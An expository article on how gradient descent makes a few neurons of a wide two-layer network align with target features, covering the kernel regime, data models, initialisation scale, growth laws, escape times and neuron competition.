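# How gradient descent learns a few features in a wide two-layer network, and how the proofs work

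## What has to be proved, and the background it needs

A two-layer neural network is a function that takes a vector x of d numbers, feeds it to m simple units called hidden neurons, and adds up the neurons' outputs with weights:

f(x) = Σ_j a_j σ(w_j · x), where j runs from 1 to m.

The vector w_j holds the input weights of neuron j, the number a_j is its output weight, and σ is a fixed nonlinear activation function, often the ReLU, σ(t) = max(0, t). Training adjusts the weights to bring f(x) close to a target y(x). In many problems the target depends on x only through a few fixed directions, called its features. When the network has far more neurons than it needs to fit such a target, and training starts from small random weights, the input weight vectors of a few neurons often end up pointing along the features. These neurons produce almost all of the output, while the weights of the others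 stay close to their initial values. Theorists have proved that this happens for several simplified kinds of data and network.

### The network and its training

The squared loss L = ½ E[(y(x) − f(x))²] measures the misfit between the network f and the target y, where E denotes an average over inputs. Averaging over the whole data distribution gives the population loss, and averaging over a finite sample gives the training loss. The difference r(x) = y(x) − f(x) is the residual, the part of the target that the network does not yet fit.

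Gradient descent moves every weight a small step down the slope of the loss. For the input weights of neuron j, a step of size η is

w_j ← w_j + η a_j E[r(x) σ′(w_j · x) x].

For the ReLU, σ′ is 1 on inputs that activate the neuron and 0 on the rest. So a neuron with a positive output weight moves towards the activating inputs where the network's output is too low, and away from those where it is too high.

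Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, dw_j/dt = −∂L/∂w_j. This differential equation is usually easier to solve than the discrete steps. Many proofs treat it first, then account for the error from finite steps. Online stochastic gradient descent (online SGD) replaces the average E with a single example at each step and never uses an example twice.

Each w_j is initialised as a random vector of typical size σ_0, the initialisation scale. In high dimension d, such a vector is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. Its overlap with a feature is the inner product of the normalised weight vector with the feature direction. This overlap has typical size 1/√d, so the squared overlap s is about 1/d. For d = 10,000, the overlap is about 0.01, which corresponds to an angle of more than 89 degrees, so a neuron that ends training aligned with a feature has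 turned through almost a right angle.

### Why the loss alone does not settle the matter

A network is overparameterised when it has more neurons than an exact fit requires. Many different settings of the weights then compute the same function, so a low loss doesn't show which of them training has reached. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) study a simple case in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*: a ReLU network that learns the linear target y(x) = β θ · x, with θ a unit vector. Since the ReLU σ satisfies σ(t) − σ(−t) = t, two neurons pointing along θ and −θ are enough, and with exactly two neurons there is no other way to fit the target. With four neurons, there are infinitely many ways. If u and v are any two vectors whose sum is βθ, one pair of neurons along u and −u can compute u · x, and a second pair along v and −v can compute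 v · x. The total is the target, although none of the four neurons has to point along θ.

At each of these misaligned fits, the residual is zero on every input, so every gradient is zero and gradient descent started there would never move. Aligned fits use the smallest total neuron strength (the sum of |a_j| times the length of w_j), but the plain squared loss does not penalize strength. A proof of where the neurons end up therefore has to follow the weights from their starting point.

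The word "overparameterised" covers a wide range of widths. Some of the theorems below need the number of neurons to grow like the sixth power of the number of training examples, while others need only a logarithmic factor more neurons than features.

### Two meanings of "sparse"

Papers in this area describe what a network learns as sparse in two senses that are easy to confuse. Target sparsity means that y depends on only a few directions of the input. Neuron sparsity means that only a few neurons do the work after training. (A further use, in which the inputs themselves are sparse combinations of a fixed dictionary of vectors, concerns the data model.)

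Theorems usually assume that the target is sparse, then show that training exploits this. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) considers polynomials of degree q that depend on k directions out of d, and proves that gradient descent learns a representation that depends only on those k directions. This takes on the order of d²k + dk^q samples, whereas the kernel methods in the next subsection need on the order of d^q. With d = 1,000, k = 2 and q = 4, that is about two million samples against a trillion, ignoring constants. The theorem is about the subspace these directions span, and does not match individual neurons to individual features. Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, stress that if training stops once the neurons have found the subspace, they are still scattered at random within it, and reaching accuracy ε can take a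 number of neurons exponential in the subspace's dimension. The paper then shows that further training of both layers, with a weight penalty that shrinks on a schedule, recovers the exact directions. In the limit, each neuron either aligns with one neuron of the target network or vanishes. Any number of neurons may still share a direction, so this is not quite neuron sparsity.

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) do prove neuron sparsity in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. They identify one neuron for each feature and prove that all the others stay tiny. The linear example lacks neuron sparsity even though its target depends on a single direction, which is as sparse as a target can be. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that from a small enough start, SGD turns every neuron close to θ or −θ, and that each neuron keeps a share of the output determined by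 its starting weights. This happens because a linear target pulls on each neuron with a strength that does not depend on the neuron's current angle, so a good starting direction doesn't make a neuron grow faster. Neuron sparsity needs a target for which better-aligned neurons grow faster, so that an early advantage compounds.

### The kernel regime and feature learning

The first general proofs that gradient descent can train wide networks to zero loss work in a regime where features play no part. Write θ_0 for all the starting weights together and β for the total change in them. If β is small, a first-order expansion gives

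f(x; θ_0 + β) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + β · ∇f(x; θ_0).

The right-hand side is linear in β, so training the network amounts to linear regression on the entries of ∇f(x; θ_0), which are random functions of x, fixed before training begins. The inner product of two such gradients, ∇f(x; θ_0) · ∇f(x′; θ_0), is called the neural tangent kernel. When the approximation holds throughout training, the network is said to be in the kernel regime, or to undergo lazy training.

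Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, attribute lazy training to the scale of the model's output. If the output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor α, a small change in the weights is enough to fit the target, and over a fixed training time the weights move by an amount of order 1/α. Increasing the width often introduces such a factor. Under ordinary random starts, a network that divides the sum over its m neurons by √m becomes lazy as m grows, while one that divides by m does not. The size of the starting weights also matters. Chizat and colleagues trained a ReLU network on a target built from three neurons, once from small weights and once from large ones. Both runs reached nearly zero training loss, but the neurons aligned with the three true directions when the starting weights were small and barely moved when they were large.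 In a 100-dimensional version, the error on new data grew with the starting scale. Tsikouras and colleagues keep the division by √m and still get full alignment, because they start from very small weights.

Feature learning means training outside the kernel regime, but some definitions are stricter than others. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) gives a weaker definition, in which the tangent kernel changes noticeably during training, and a stronger one, in which it also becomes better aligned with the task. The claim that individual neurons align with individual features is more detailed than either definition.

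A proof in the kernel regime cannot be extended to reach that claim, because its central step contradicts the claim. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du et al., 2018) is the standard example. It proves that the training loss of a ReLU network falls to zero at a geometric rate if the width is at least of order n⁶, where n is the number of training examples. The argument depends on every weight vector staying within a distance of order 1/n² of its start, so that almost no neuron switches on or off for any training example. For a thousand examples that distance is below one millionth, while the weight vectors have length about √d, where d is the input dimension. To align with a feature, a neuron must move a distance comparable to its own length. The proof therefore shows that a typical neuron does not align with any feature, and that the network fits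 the data through the combined effect of many tiny movements.

The restriction also reduces accuracy. *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) compares the linearised network with the fully trained one on quadratic targets, with unlimited data. When there are fewer neurons than input dimensions, the linearised network can fit the target only along its initial random directions, while full training finds the target's most important directions. For a target with one relevant direction and a network with half as many neurons as inputs, the paper's formulas give the linearised network a quarter of the error of a constant prediction, and the fully trained network zero error. For quadratic targets, the gap disappears once there are as many neurons as input dimensions. Ghorbani and colleagues expected it to persist for higher-degree polynomials,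 which a linearised network cannot fit when its width is proportional to the input dimension.

Neurons do seem to turn away from their initial directions during training. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove that most neurons in a two-layer ReLU network end up nearly uncorrelated with their initial weights, with a cosine below a small constant such as 0.2. They observe the same in the image classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-34. This rules out the kernel regime as a description of those networks, but it does not by itself identify the directions the neurons have found.

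### The shape of the typical theorem

The proof must show that, with high probability over the random start and the data, by a stated time each feature has a winning neuron whose overlap with the feature is close to 1 and whose size matches the feature's weight in the target. It must also show that, at that time, every competing neuron is still small and the loss on new data is small.

Ren and colleagues prove a statement of this form. Their inputs are Gaussian, and their target is a sum of P terms, one for each of P perpendicular features. The term for feature p has a coefficient a_p, called the feature strength. They tie each neuron's output weight to the squared length of its weight vector, so that a single number measures the neuron's contribution. A width of order P log P is enough to learn all P features. After enough steps of online SGD, each winning neuron has s close to 1 and a squared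 length close to the a_p of its feature, while every competing neuron has a squared length below a high power of 1/d. The starting weights and the feature strengths together determine which neuron wins which feature. This is related to the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a large random network already contains a small subnetwork with favourable starting weights.

One condition of the probability bound is that the dimension d must be very large. The lower bound on d includes, among other factors, the eighth power of a quantity that grows with the numbers of neurons and features. Even for two features, ten neurons and a failure probability of 0.1, d must exceed 10²⁶ if the constants are set to one. The result therefore describes the limit of large d, and whether networks of realistic size behave the same way has to be tested by experiment.

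"Small loss on new data" also has to be read carefully, because it means new data from the same distribution. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) uses the same style of proof for a case where the network learns the wrong feature. The correct label depends on the product of two input coordinates, and a third coordinate agrees with the label on all but a vanishing fraction of examples. The proof splits each weight vector into a part along the useful directions, a part along the misleading coordinate and a remainder, and bounds the growth of each. The misleading part grows exponentially fast and suppresses the useful one. Accuracy tends to 100% on the majority of examples and to zero on the minority where the third coordinate disagrees with the label. A theorem about alignment therefore has to specify which features the weights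 align with, and these need not be the ones a human observer would consider useful.

In 2024, Zhou and Ge still listed following the training of both layers at once, between the early and final stages, as an open problem. Ren et al. and Tsikouras et al. have since done this for particular targets.

### One residual for all neurons

The difficulty comes from the residual r(x). It is the only quantity in the gradient step above that links neuron j to the other neurons, but it contains the output of the whole network.

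For example, suppose the target has two perpendicular features, v_1 with strength 0.8 and v_2 with strength 0.6, so that y(x) = 0.8 h(v_1 · x) + 0.6 h(v_2 · x), where h is scaled so that each h term has average square 1, and the two terms are uncorrelated. The network has three neurons. At the start all three are tiny, so the residual is almost exactly y and the loss is ½(0.64 + 0.36) = 0.5. Suppose neuron 1 later points along v_1 and contributes 0.4 h(v_1 · x), while the other two are still negligible. The residual is now 0.4 h(v_1 · x) + 0.6 h(v_2 · x), the loss is 0.26, and the pull of v_1 on neurons 2 and 3 is half of what it was. Once neuron 1 contributes the full 0.8 h(v_1 · x), that pull disappears (this is called deflation), the loss is 0.18, and only v_2 still attracts the other two neurons.

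So the growth of neuron 3 along v_1 depends on how far neuron 1 has progressed, and neuron 1's progress depends on how little neurons 2 and 3 have added to the output. Bounding any one neuron therefore requires knowing the residual, which requires bounds on all the neurons. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes an approximate way around this circularity for networks with a small initialisation scale. Neurons that are still tiny add almost nothing to the residual, so they evolve almost independently until one of them becomes large. The paper proves that, for one simple class of networks, training follows this description exactly in the limit of zero initialisation scale, but it leaves the general case open.

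Induction over iterations resolves this circularity. We assume a list of bounds on all the neurons at every iteration up to t. Together, these bounds determine the residual closely enough for us to compute each neuron's next step separately. We then check that every bound still holds at t + 1. Du and colleagues also use induction, but their bounds keep every neuron near its initial value, whereas a proof of feature learning needs bounds that let the winning neurons grow and limit the growth of the competing ones.

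The rest of the proof follows from that need. We first choose a setting where the residual is simple enough to control, then derive the law for how a single neuron's overlap grows. This law determines how much a head start helps, and it gives the bounds for the induction. Real training uses samples instead of exact averages, so we next count how many samples keep the random error below the gap between the winner and its competitors. For targets with several features, the proof must handle one deflation after another. It must then show that the alignment lasts until training ends. Finally, simulations test whether the predicted winners and escape times (the moments when overlaps leave their small starting range) appear at dimensions far below those in the theorems.

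## Choosing the data model, the network and the starting scale

The residual depends on the data, the form of the network and the starting weights, so we have to specify all three before bounding the growth of a single neuron. These choices determine how hard the later steps are and how general the theorem is.

### Four data models

Four data models recur in this literature.

| Data model | Formula | What it makes easy | What it leaves out |
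|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of single-direction functions | x ~ N(0, I_d); y = Σ_p a_p h(v_p · x), with perpendicular unit vectors v_p | The population loss depends only on lengths and angles of vectors | Any structure in the inputs |
| Signal patch and noise patch | x consists of yμ and ξ, in either order; y = ±1; ξ is Gaussian and perpendicular to μ | Learning the signal and memorising the noise are separate quantities | Competition between several features |
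| Sparse dictionary | x = Mz + ξ; y = sign(w* · z); z has about k nonzero entries out of d | Each input contains few features, so they seldom interfere | Features that tend to occur together |
| XOR and sparse parity | x uniform on {−1, 1}^d; y = product of x_i over a hidden set of k coordinates (XOR is k = 2) | An exact solution is known, and so are lower bounds on the cost of finding one | Noise, and features of unequal strength |

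In the Gaussian model, averages over inputs reduce to inner products. Take h to be the fourth Hermite polynomial, h(t) = (t⁴ − 6t² + 3)/√24. (Hermite polynomials are a family of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another when t is a standard Gaussian variable.) Then, for any two unit vectors u and v,

E[h(u · x) h(v · x)] = (u · v)⁴.

Ren and colleagues allow any even h whose Hermite expansion starts at degree 4 or above, under mild smoothness conditions. Because h is even, a neuron along −v_p fits as well as one along v_p, so the sign of a neuron's initial overlap with v_p doesn't matter.

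Real inputs are much less uniform than Gaussian ones. Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026), in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, cite estimates that the 784-pixel digit images of the MNIST dataset vary along only about 15 dimensions. They propose a model in which the input coordinates form a few clusters, each made up of noisy copies of one hidden ±1 variable, and the label is a function of the hidden variables. When the signal is strong, the number of examples their two-layer network needs grows only like a power of log d, whereas under the Gaussian model it typically grows like a power of d. Gaussian theorems therefore require so many examples partly because the inputs lack structure.

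Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) give further evidence in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. Averaging ten independently trained image classifiers raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 71.7% to 76.9%, but gave no consistent gain on synthetic Gaussian-like data. Their explanation is that an image often contains several features that each suffice to classify it, and that networks with different random starts learn different ones.

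The patch model is a simplified picture of an image in which only one region matters. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) apply each neuron to both patches and add the results. Gradient descent then adds only multiples of μ and of the training noise vectors ξ_1, …, ξ_n to a weight vector, so the proof can follow n + 1 coefficients per neuron instead of d coordinates. Since μ · ξ = 0, the linear rule that sums μ · x over the two patches and takes the sign is always right. But when d exceeds n, a network can also fit the training set using the noise alone, and then its predictions on new data are useless. Whether the network learns the signal or fits the noise depends on the sample size and the signal-to-noise ratio.

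Allen-Zhu and Li's ensemble paper uses a harder version, with k classes, two features per class and k² patches. Weak copies of irrelevant features, of size up to k^(−1.5), appear in every patch. A linear rule sums these copies over all the patches, and the total can reach √k, which swamps a signal of constant size.

Allen-Zhu and Li's *Feature Purification* uses the dictionary model, in which the columns of M are the features and the nonzero entries of z have size between 1/√k and 1. The noise can have a larger norm than the signal, but a neuron with a suitable threshold filters out most of it by responding only when its own feature is present. The model assumes that the entries of z are independent, so it cannot represent features that usually appear together, such as wheels and headlights.

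Parity looks as if it has no feature directions, since no single coordinate says anything about the label. For XOR the identity

x_1 x_2 = ¼[(x_1 + x_2)² − (x_1 − x_2)²]

brings them out: they are the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the plane of the two relevant coordinates. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, extend this to general k with the activation z^k and 2^k neurons, one for each pattern of signs on the relevant coordinates. The output of that network is exactly k! · 2^k times the label on every input, so the proof has an explicit target for the trained weights. Parity also comes with a benchmark. Any method that relies only on approximate averages over the data needs on the order of d^k such averages.

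### The second layer

The simplest choice is to fix the output weights. Cao and colleagues set them to +1/m or −1/m, *Feature Purification* sets them all to 1, and Kou and colleagues draw them at random from ±1. Each neuron is then described by its input weights alone. But a neuron whose output weight has the wrong sign for a feature can never help fit it, so the network needs enough neurons to cover both signs.

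Layerwise training is a compromise that trains the input weights with the output weights frozen, then trains the output weights with the input weights frozen, which is an ordinary convex problem. Cornacchia and Massoulié take a single gradient step on the first layer, with output weights so small that the network's output is negligible in the residual. Other analyses, including that of Kou and colleagues, replace the loss with 1 − y f(x), called the correlation loss. Its gradient contains the label instead of the residual that appears with the squared loss, so the neurons do not interact. This removes the circularity described earlier, but it also removes deflation, so a feature keeps attracting neurons after one of them has fitted it. Ren and colleagues point out that, for features of very unequal strength, an earlier layerwise analysis of their target needed a width exponential in 1/a_min,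 where a_min is the smallest feature strength.

Training both layers together is closest to practice and requires tracking two quantities per neuron in the proof. In the linear problem of Tsikouras and colleagues, |a_j| grows in proportion to the component of w_j along its target direction, and that component grows in proportion to |a_j|. Their sum therefore grows exponentially while their difference decays, so the layers become balanced. The proof must also show that no output weight changes sign during training.

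Tying the layers builds this balance in from the start. For a ReLU network under gradient flow, a² and |w|² change at the same rate, because

d(a_j²)/dt = 2a_j E[r(x) σ(w_j · x)] = d|w_j|²/dt.

(The second equality uses t σ′(t) = σ(t), which holds for the ReLU.) If |a_j| = |w_j| at the start, this remains true, and a neuron with a positive output weight contributes |w_j|² σ(w̄_j · x), where w̄_j = w_j/|w_j| is its direction. Ren and colleagues take this form as the definition of their network and replace σ by h:

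f(x) = Σ_j |w_j|² h(w̄_j · x).

Direction and size are now separate variables, and in Ren and colleagues' setting a neuron's size grows only after its direction has aligned, which greatly helps keep the competing neurons small. But the tied form requires positive feature strengths, because all its output weights are positive. The network also uses the same function h as the target, which a practitioner would not know. Ren and colleagues expect a similar argument to work with separate output weights but do not prove it.

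For the running example, with strengths 0.8 and 0.6, h the fourth Hermite polynomial and s_jp the squared overlap of neuron j with v_p, the population loss of the tied network is

L = 0.5 − Σ_j |w_j|² (0.8 s_j1² + 0.6 s_j2²) + ½ Σ_j Σ_l |w_j|² |w_l|² (w̄_j · w̄_l)⁴.

The middle term attracts neurons to the features, and the last term contains every interaction between neurons. If neuron 1 lies on v_1 with |w_1|² = 0.4 and the other neurons are negligible, the loss is 0.5 − 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.26, as before.

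### The activation

With a plain ReLU, σ′ is the same for a neuron that is barely active on an input as for one that is strongly active, so it does not give a larger gradient to neurons that start out better. The jump in σ′ at zero also complicates the sampling argument.

With a power of the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z)^q with q > 2, a neuron's early lead compounds. The derivative is q z^(q−1) for positive z, so for q = 3 a neuron with twice the inner product has four times the derivative. Cao and colleagues use this activation, but it makes neurons progress at very uneven speeds. Kou and colleagues have the same problem with z^k and solve it with sign SGD, which moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction of its gradient, or not at all if the gradient is below a threshold. All neurons then progress at the same pace, which helps the network learn parity from few samples but removes the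 competition that produces neuron sparsity.

The smoothed ReLU combines the two shapes. In Allen-Zhu and Li's ensemble paper it is

- 0 for z ≤ 0,
- z^q/(qϱ^(q−1)) for 0 ≤ z ≤ ϱ,
- z − (1 − 1/q)ϱ for z ≥ ϱ,

with a small threshold ϱ. The value and the slope match at ϱ. For q = 4, an input of 0.1ϱ gives an output of 0.000025ϱ, which is 4,000 times smaller than the plain ReLU's. Weak noise spread over many patches therefore adds up to very little, while strong signals pass almost unchanged. The analysis has to treat the two ranges separately: neurons compete in the power range, and afterwards the winners grow in the linear one.

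*Feature Purification* smooths the ReLU differently, by adding Gaussian noise to its input. It also subtracts a bias (a threshold) that starts near σ_0 √(log d), the same order as a neuron's largest starting inner product with any feature. The algorithm raises this bias on a schedule that Allen-Zhu and Li set by hand. They say that a trainable bias would also work when the noise is large enough, but that the proof would be much longer.

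### How small the starting weights must be

The starting weights must be small enough that the residual almost equals the target. In the tied network, the influence of another neuron l contains the factor |w_l|², while the influence of feature p contains a_p. Ren and colleagues set |w_j| = σ_0 = d^(−C) for a large constant C. Even with C = 1 and d = 10,000, |w_l|² is 10⁻⁸, compared with strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 in the running example, so the three neurons move almost as if each were alone. Making σ_0 even smaller has little effect here on the accuracy of the final sizes, which depends on σ_0 only through log(1/σ_0²).

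Cao and colleagues need a lower limit as well. Their σ_0 is the standard deviation of each entry of the weight vector, so the whole vector has length about σ_0 √d. If the signal and the noise patch both have length about 1 and q = 3, their condition becomes, up to logarithmic factors,

n/√d ≤ σ_0 ≤ 1/(m² n).

The upper limit keeps the initial output small, so the derivative of the cross-entropy loss stays at a constant level for every training example until some neuron has learned something substantial. The lower limit keeps the starting inner products from falling below an error term, which arises because noise vectors from different examples are not exactly perpendicular. Fitting one of them slightly changes the neuron's response to the others, by up to about n/√d in total.

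Both limits on σ_0 can hold only if d is at least m⁴n⁴, which is also the theorem's condition on the dimension. For m = 10 and n = 100, d must be at least 10¹². At d = 10¹⁴, σ_0 may lie between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

With σ_0 in that range, a weight vector starts with a length between 100 and 1,000, while the part that training adds along μ is at most logarithmic in the training time. The neuron's response to μ becomes large compared with its response to noise, but its weight vector hardly turns towards μ. Cao and colleagues therefore prove that a neuron learns the feature as measured by the inner product w · μ, not by the normalised overlap that Ren and colleagues control. The leftover random part of the weight vector does no harm because new noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to it.

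An ordinary initialisation can also give small inner products with the features. The ensemble paper uses a standard deviation of 1/√k per entry, which Allen-Zhu and Li describe as the most standard choice in practice. For large k, the inner products start below ϱ, where the smoothed ReLU is nearly flat.

### What width buys

A wide network has more chances of a good start. The overlap of a random direction with a fixed feature is close to g/√d, where g is a standard Gaussian variable, so the average squared overlap is 1/d. For large u, the probability that |g| exceeds u is approximately

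√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2)/u.

With m independent neurons, the expected number above u is m times this. Setting u² = 2c log m turns it into roughly m^(1−c), up to a factor of order 1/√(log m). If c is slightly above 1, the expected number tends to zero, so with high probability there is no such neuron. If c is slightly below 1, it tends to infinity, and because the neurons are independent at least one almost certainly exceeds u. The best squared overlap is therefore about

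2 log(m)/d.

The neglected factor matters at moderate widths. For m = 1,000, the formula gives 13.8/d, while the median of the true maximum is about 11.5/d. The formula's value also grows slowly with width, only doubling when m increases from a thousand to a million.

A wider network is also less likely to start from an unfavorable initialization. Cao and colleagues need at least one neuron whose starting inner product with μ is more than half a standard deviation above zero. A single neuron meets this condition with probability 0.31, so with twenty neurons the probability that none does is below 0.001.

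A large initial inner product with one feature does not guarantee that a neuron will learn it if the neuron's inner product with another feature is nearly as large. In *Feature Purification*, a neuron is sure to learn a feature if its squared inner product with that feature is above 2.02 σ_0² log d and those with all other features are below 2.01 σ_0² log d, a gap of half a percent. With slightly more neurons than features (m about d^1.01), every feature has at least one such neuron, and at most d^0.01 neurons could learn it.

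For the Gaussian model, Ren and colleagues guarantee each winner a lead of only order δ/(m²P) over later neurons on the same feature, where δ is the allowed failure probability. With ten neurons, two features and δ = 0.1, their formula gives 0.013%. This is a worst-case bound over all pairs of neurons. The typical relative lead in squared overlap is much larger, of order 1/log m, but the proof has to use the guaranteed lead. Extra neurons improve the best start, but they also shrink the guaranteed lead and so raise the dimension that the theorem requires.

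In the running example, let d = 10,000 and suppose that the three neurons start with these squared overlaps, in units of 1/d:

| | With v_1 (strength 0.8) | With v_2 (strength 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Neuron 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Neuron 1 has the best start for v_1, and neuron 2 has the best start for v_2. Neuron 3 has a fairly good start for v_1, so its growth needs the most careful bound.

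### How a poor choice shows

If the starting weights are too large, training enters the kernel regime, where the training loss gets close to zero while the weights barely move.

If the initial weights are too small, the loss stays on its initial plateau for longer, by an amount that depends on the network. With a ReLU raised to the power q, the gradient shrinks faster than the weights do, and the first stage in Cao and colleagues' proof takes time proportional to 1/σ_0^(q−2). Reducing σ_0 tenfold makes this stage ten times longer for q = 3 and a hundred times longer for q = 4. In the plain ReLU network of Tsikouras and colleagues, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the weights, so at a fixed learning rate the delay grows only logarithmically in 1/σ_0. In the tied network, a neuron turns at a speed that does not depend on its length, and σ_0 does not appear in the escape time.

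The effect of assuming perpendicular features is harder to notice, because nothing in the training run goes wrong. When v_1 and v_2 are perpendicular, a neuron lying exactly on v_1 gets no sideways pull from v_2. If their inner product is 0.3 instead, v_2 in the running example pulls that neuron off v_1 with a strength proportional to 0.6 × 0.3³, or about 0.016, until another neuron fits v_2. The pull is small only because h starts at degree 4. With a degree-2 function, it would be proportional to 0.6 × 0.3, about eleven times as much. Allen-Zhu and Li state that their results carry over to dictionaries with nearly perpendicular features, but that does not cover an inner product of 0.3.

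They also assumed perpendicular features to show that gradient descent itself mixes features. They prove that each neuron that learns a single feature also picks up a small amount of nearly all the others, of relative size about k/d each. Correlations between features cannot cause this mixing, because the features in their model are exactly perpendicular.

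## How one neuron grows and how neurons compete

While the residual is almost equal to the target, we can analyze each neuron separately. The first part of the proof then reduces to a differential equation for a single number, the neuron's component along a feature. The exponent in that equation determines whether a small initial advantage grows into a large one.

### The growth law

Write N(w; x) for the output that a neuron with weight vector w adds to the network. While r is close to y, gradient flow on the squared loss becomes

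dw/dt = ∇_w E[y(x) N(w; x)],

so the neuron follows the gradient of its own correlation with the target. Suppose that the target has one feature v of strength a, y(x) = a h_q(v · x), where h_q is the Hermite polynomial of degree q, scaled to have average square 1. Let the neuron's output be N(w; x) = |w|^q h_q(w̄ · x), with w̄ = w/|w| as before. The identity given earlier for degree 4 holds for every degree:

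E[h_q(w̄ · x) h_q(v · x)] = (w̄ · v)^q.

The correlation is therefore a u^q, where u = w · v is the neuron's component along the feature. Its gradient is q a u^(q−1) v. The weight vector moves only along v, and

du/dt = c u^(q−1), with c = qa.

The same law appears in other settings with a different constant. In the patch model of Cao and colleagues, u is the inner product w · μ, q is the power of the ReLU, and c depends on the length of μ and the number of neurons. A plain ReLU network with both layers trained behaves like the q = 2 case, because its two layers grow in proportion to each other.

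In the tied network of Ren and colleagues, the quantity to follow is the overlap w̄ · v. When h is the fourth Hermite polynomial, the overlap grows at the rate 4a(w̄ · v)³(1 − s), where s = (w̄ · v)². The chain rule then gives

ds/dt = 8a s²(1 − s).

The factor 1 − s stops the growth as the overlap approaches 1. While s is small, we can drop this factor and use ds/dt = 8a s². The overlap follows the growth law with q = 4 and s follows it with q = 3, but both describe the same motion and give the same escape time.

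When the target nonlinearity has several Hermite terms, the non-constant term of lowest degree dominates while the overlap is small. Its degree is called the information exponent, and it is the q in the growth law for the overlap. A higher information exponent means a weaker gradient at the start.

In the full equation of Ren and colleagues, a term for the other features slows the growth slightly. For neuron 1 in the running example, the term from the second feature is about 370,000 times smaller than the term from the first.

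### Escape times

For q = 2 the solution is exponential growth, u = u_0 e^(ct), where u_0 is the starting value. For q > 2, dividing both sides by u^(q−1) and integrating gives

u = u_0 (1 − (q−2) c u_0^(q−2) t)^(−1/(q−2)).

This expression diverges at the finite time

T = 1/((q−2) c u_0^(q−2)).

A real neuron doesn't diverge, since the growth law stops applying once the overlap saturates or the residual changes. But T is still a good estimate of the escape time, because a neuron spends nearly all of that time close to its starting value. For ds/dt = 8a s², the solution is

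s = 1/(1/s_0 − 8at), with T = 1/(8a s_0).

Here s takes until T/2 to double, then reaches ten times its starting value at 0.9T and a hundred times at 0.99T. Under exponential growth, every doubling would take equally long. Because s does most of its growing just before T, the loss can stay flat for most of training and then drop suddenly. Ren and colleagues prove that s stays below 1/√d until shortly before T and is close to 1 shortly after T, where both gaps are small fractions of T.

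The escape time depends strongly on the information exponent, because s starts near 1/d. The following table gives the escape times when h is a single Hermite polynomial, a = 1, and the neuron starts at s_0 = 1/10,000.

| Degree of h | Growth law for small s | Escape time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ds/dt = 4as | about 2.3 |
| 4 | ds/dt = 8as² | 1,250 |
| 6 | ds/dt = 12as³ | about 4.2 million |

In terms of the dimension, these times grow like log d, d and d².

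The sign of u_0 matters only when q is odd. With q = 3, a neuron that starts at a negative u moves towards zero more and more slowly and never crosses it.

### Shares and the softmax form

Proofs about competition need to compare neurons, and for this it helps to follow each neuron's share of a total. Let u_1, …, u_m be positive quantities, and let g_j be the relative growth rate of u_j, so that d log u_j/dt = g_j. Write G_j(t) for the integral of g_j from time 0 to t. Then u_j(t) = u_j(0) e^(G_j(t)), and the share p_j = u_j/Σ_i u_i is

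p_j = exp(log u_j(0) + G_j) / Σ_i exp(log u_i(0) + G_i).

This is the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The score of neuron j is the logarithm of its starting value plus the growth it has accumulated. Differentiating log p_j gives

dp_j/dt = p_j (g_j − ḡ), where ḡ = Σ_i p_i g_i.

So a neuron's share rises when its growth rate is above the average and falls when it is below. Evolutionary biologists call this the replicator equation, where p_j is the proportion of a type in a population and g_j is its fitness. Lee-Jenkins (2025), in *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction*, derives the same equation from a discrete update called multiplicative weights by taking the step size η to zero. Each update multiplies every share by e^(ηg_j), then rescales the shares to sum to 1.

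The network has no softmax layer. The formula is an identity that holds for any positive quantities with well-defined growth rates, so it does not by itself say which neuron wins. That depends on g_j, and the growth law gives

g_j = c_j u_j^(q−2).

For q = 2, g_j is constant, and the shares are the softmax of scores that rise at fixed speeds. For q > 2, g_j depends on u_j, so a neuron's current size feeds back into its score, and the shares are better described as "softmax-like".

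With ds/dt = 8a s² and all neurons on the same feature, the growth rate of neuron j is 8a s_j. Writing S for the sum of all the s_j, the replicator equation becomes

dp_j/dt = 8aS · p_j (p_j − Σ_i p_i²).

The factor 8aS changes only the speed. *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent* (Dexheimer, Gaudlitz and Schmidt-Hieber, 2025) analyses the equation without this factor in a model of biological learning, where several input neurons feed one output neuron and p_j is the probability that input neuron j triggers the output neuron's next spike. The paper proves that the leader's share tends to 1 and that its lead over every other share never falls below its starting value. Shares that start equal stay equal, but a random start almost never produces an exact tie. The result still holds with random noise in the updates if the learning rate is small compared with the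 square of the initial lead.

### When a head start decides the outcome

Take two neurons on the same feature, with u_1 > u_2 > 0. The growth law gives

d log(u_1/u_2)/dt = c (u_1^(q−2) − u_2^(q−2)).

For q = 2 the right-hand side is zero, so a neuron that starts 25% ahead stays 25% ahead. For q > 2 it is positive and increasing, so the lead widens faster and faster. For q = 1 both neurons move at the same constant speed, so the relative lead shrinks.

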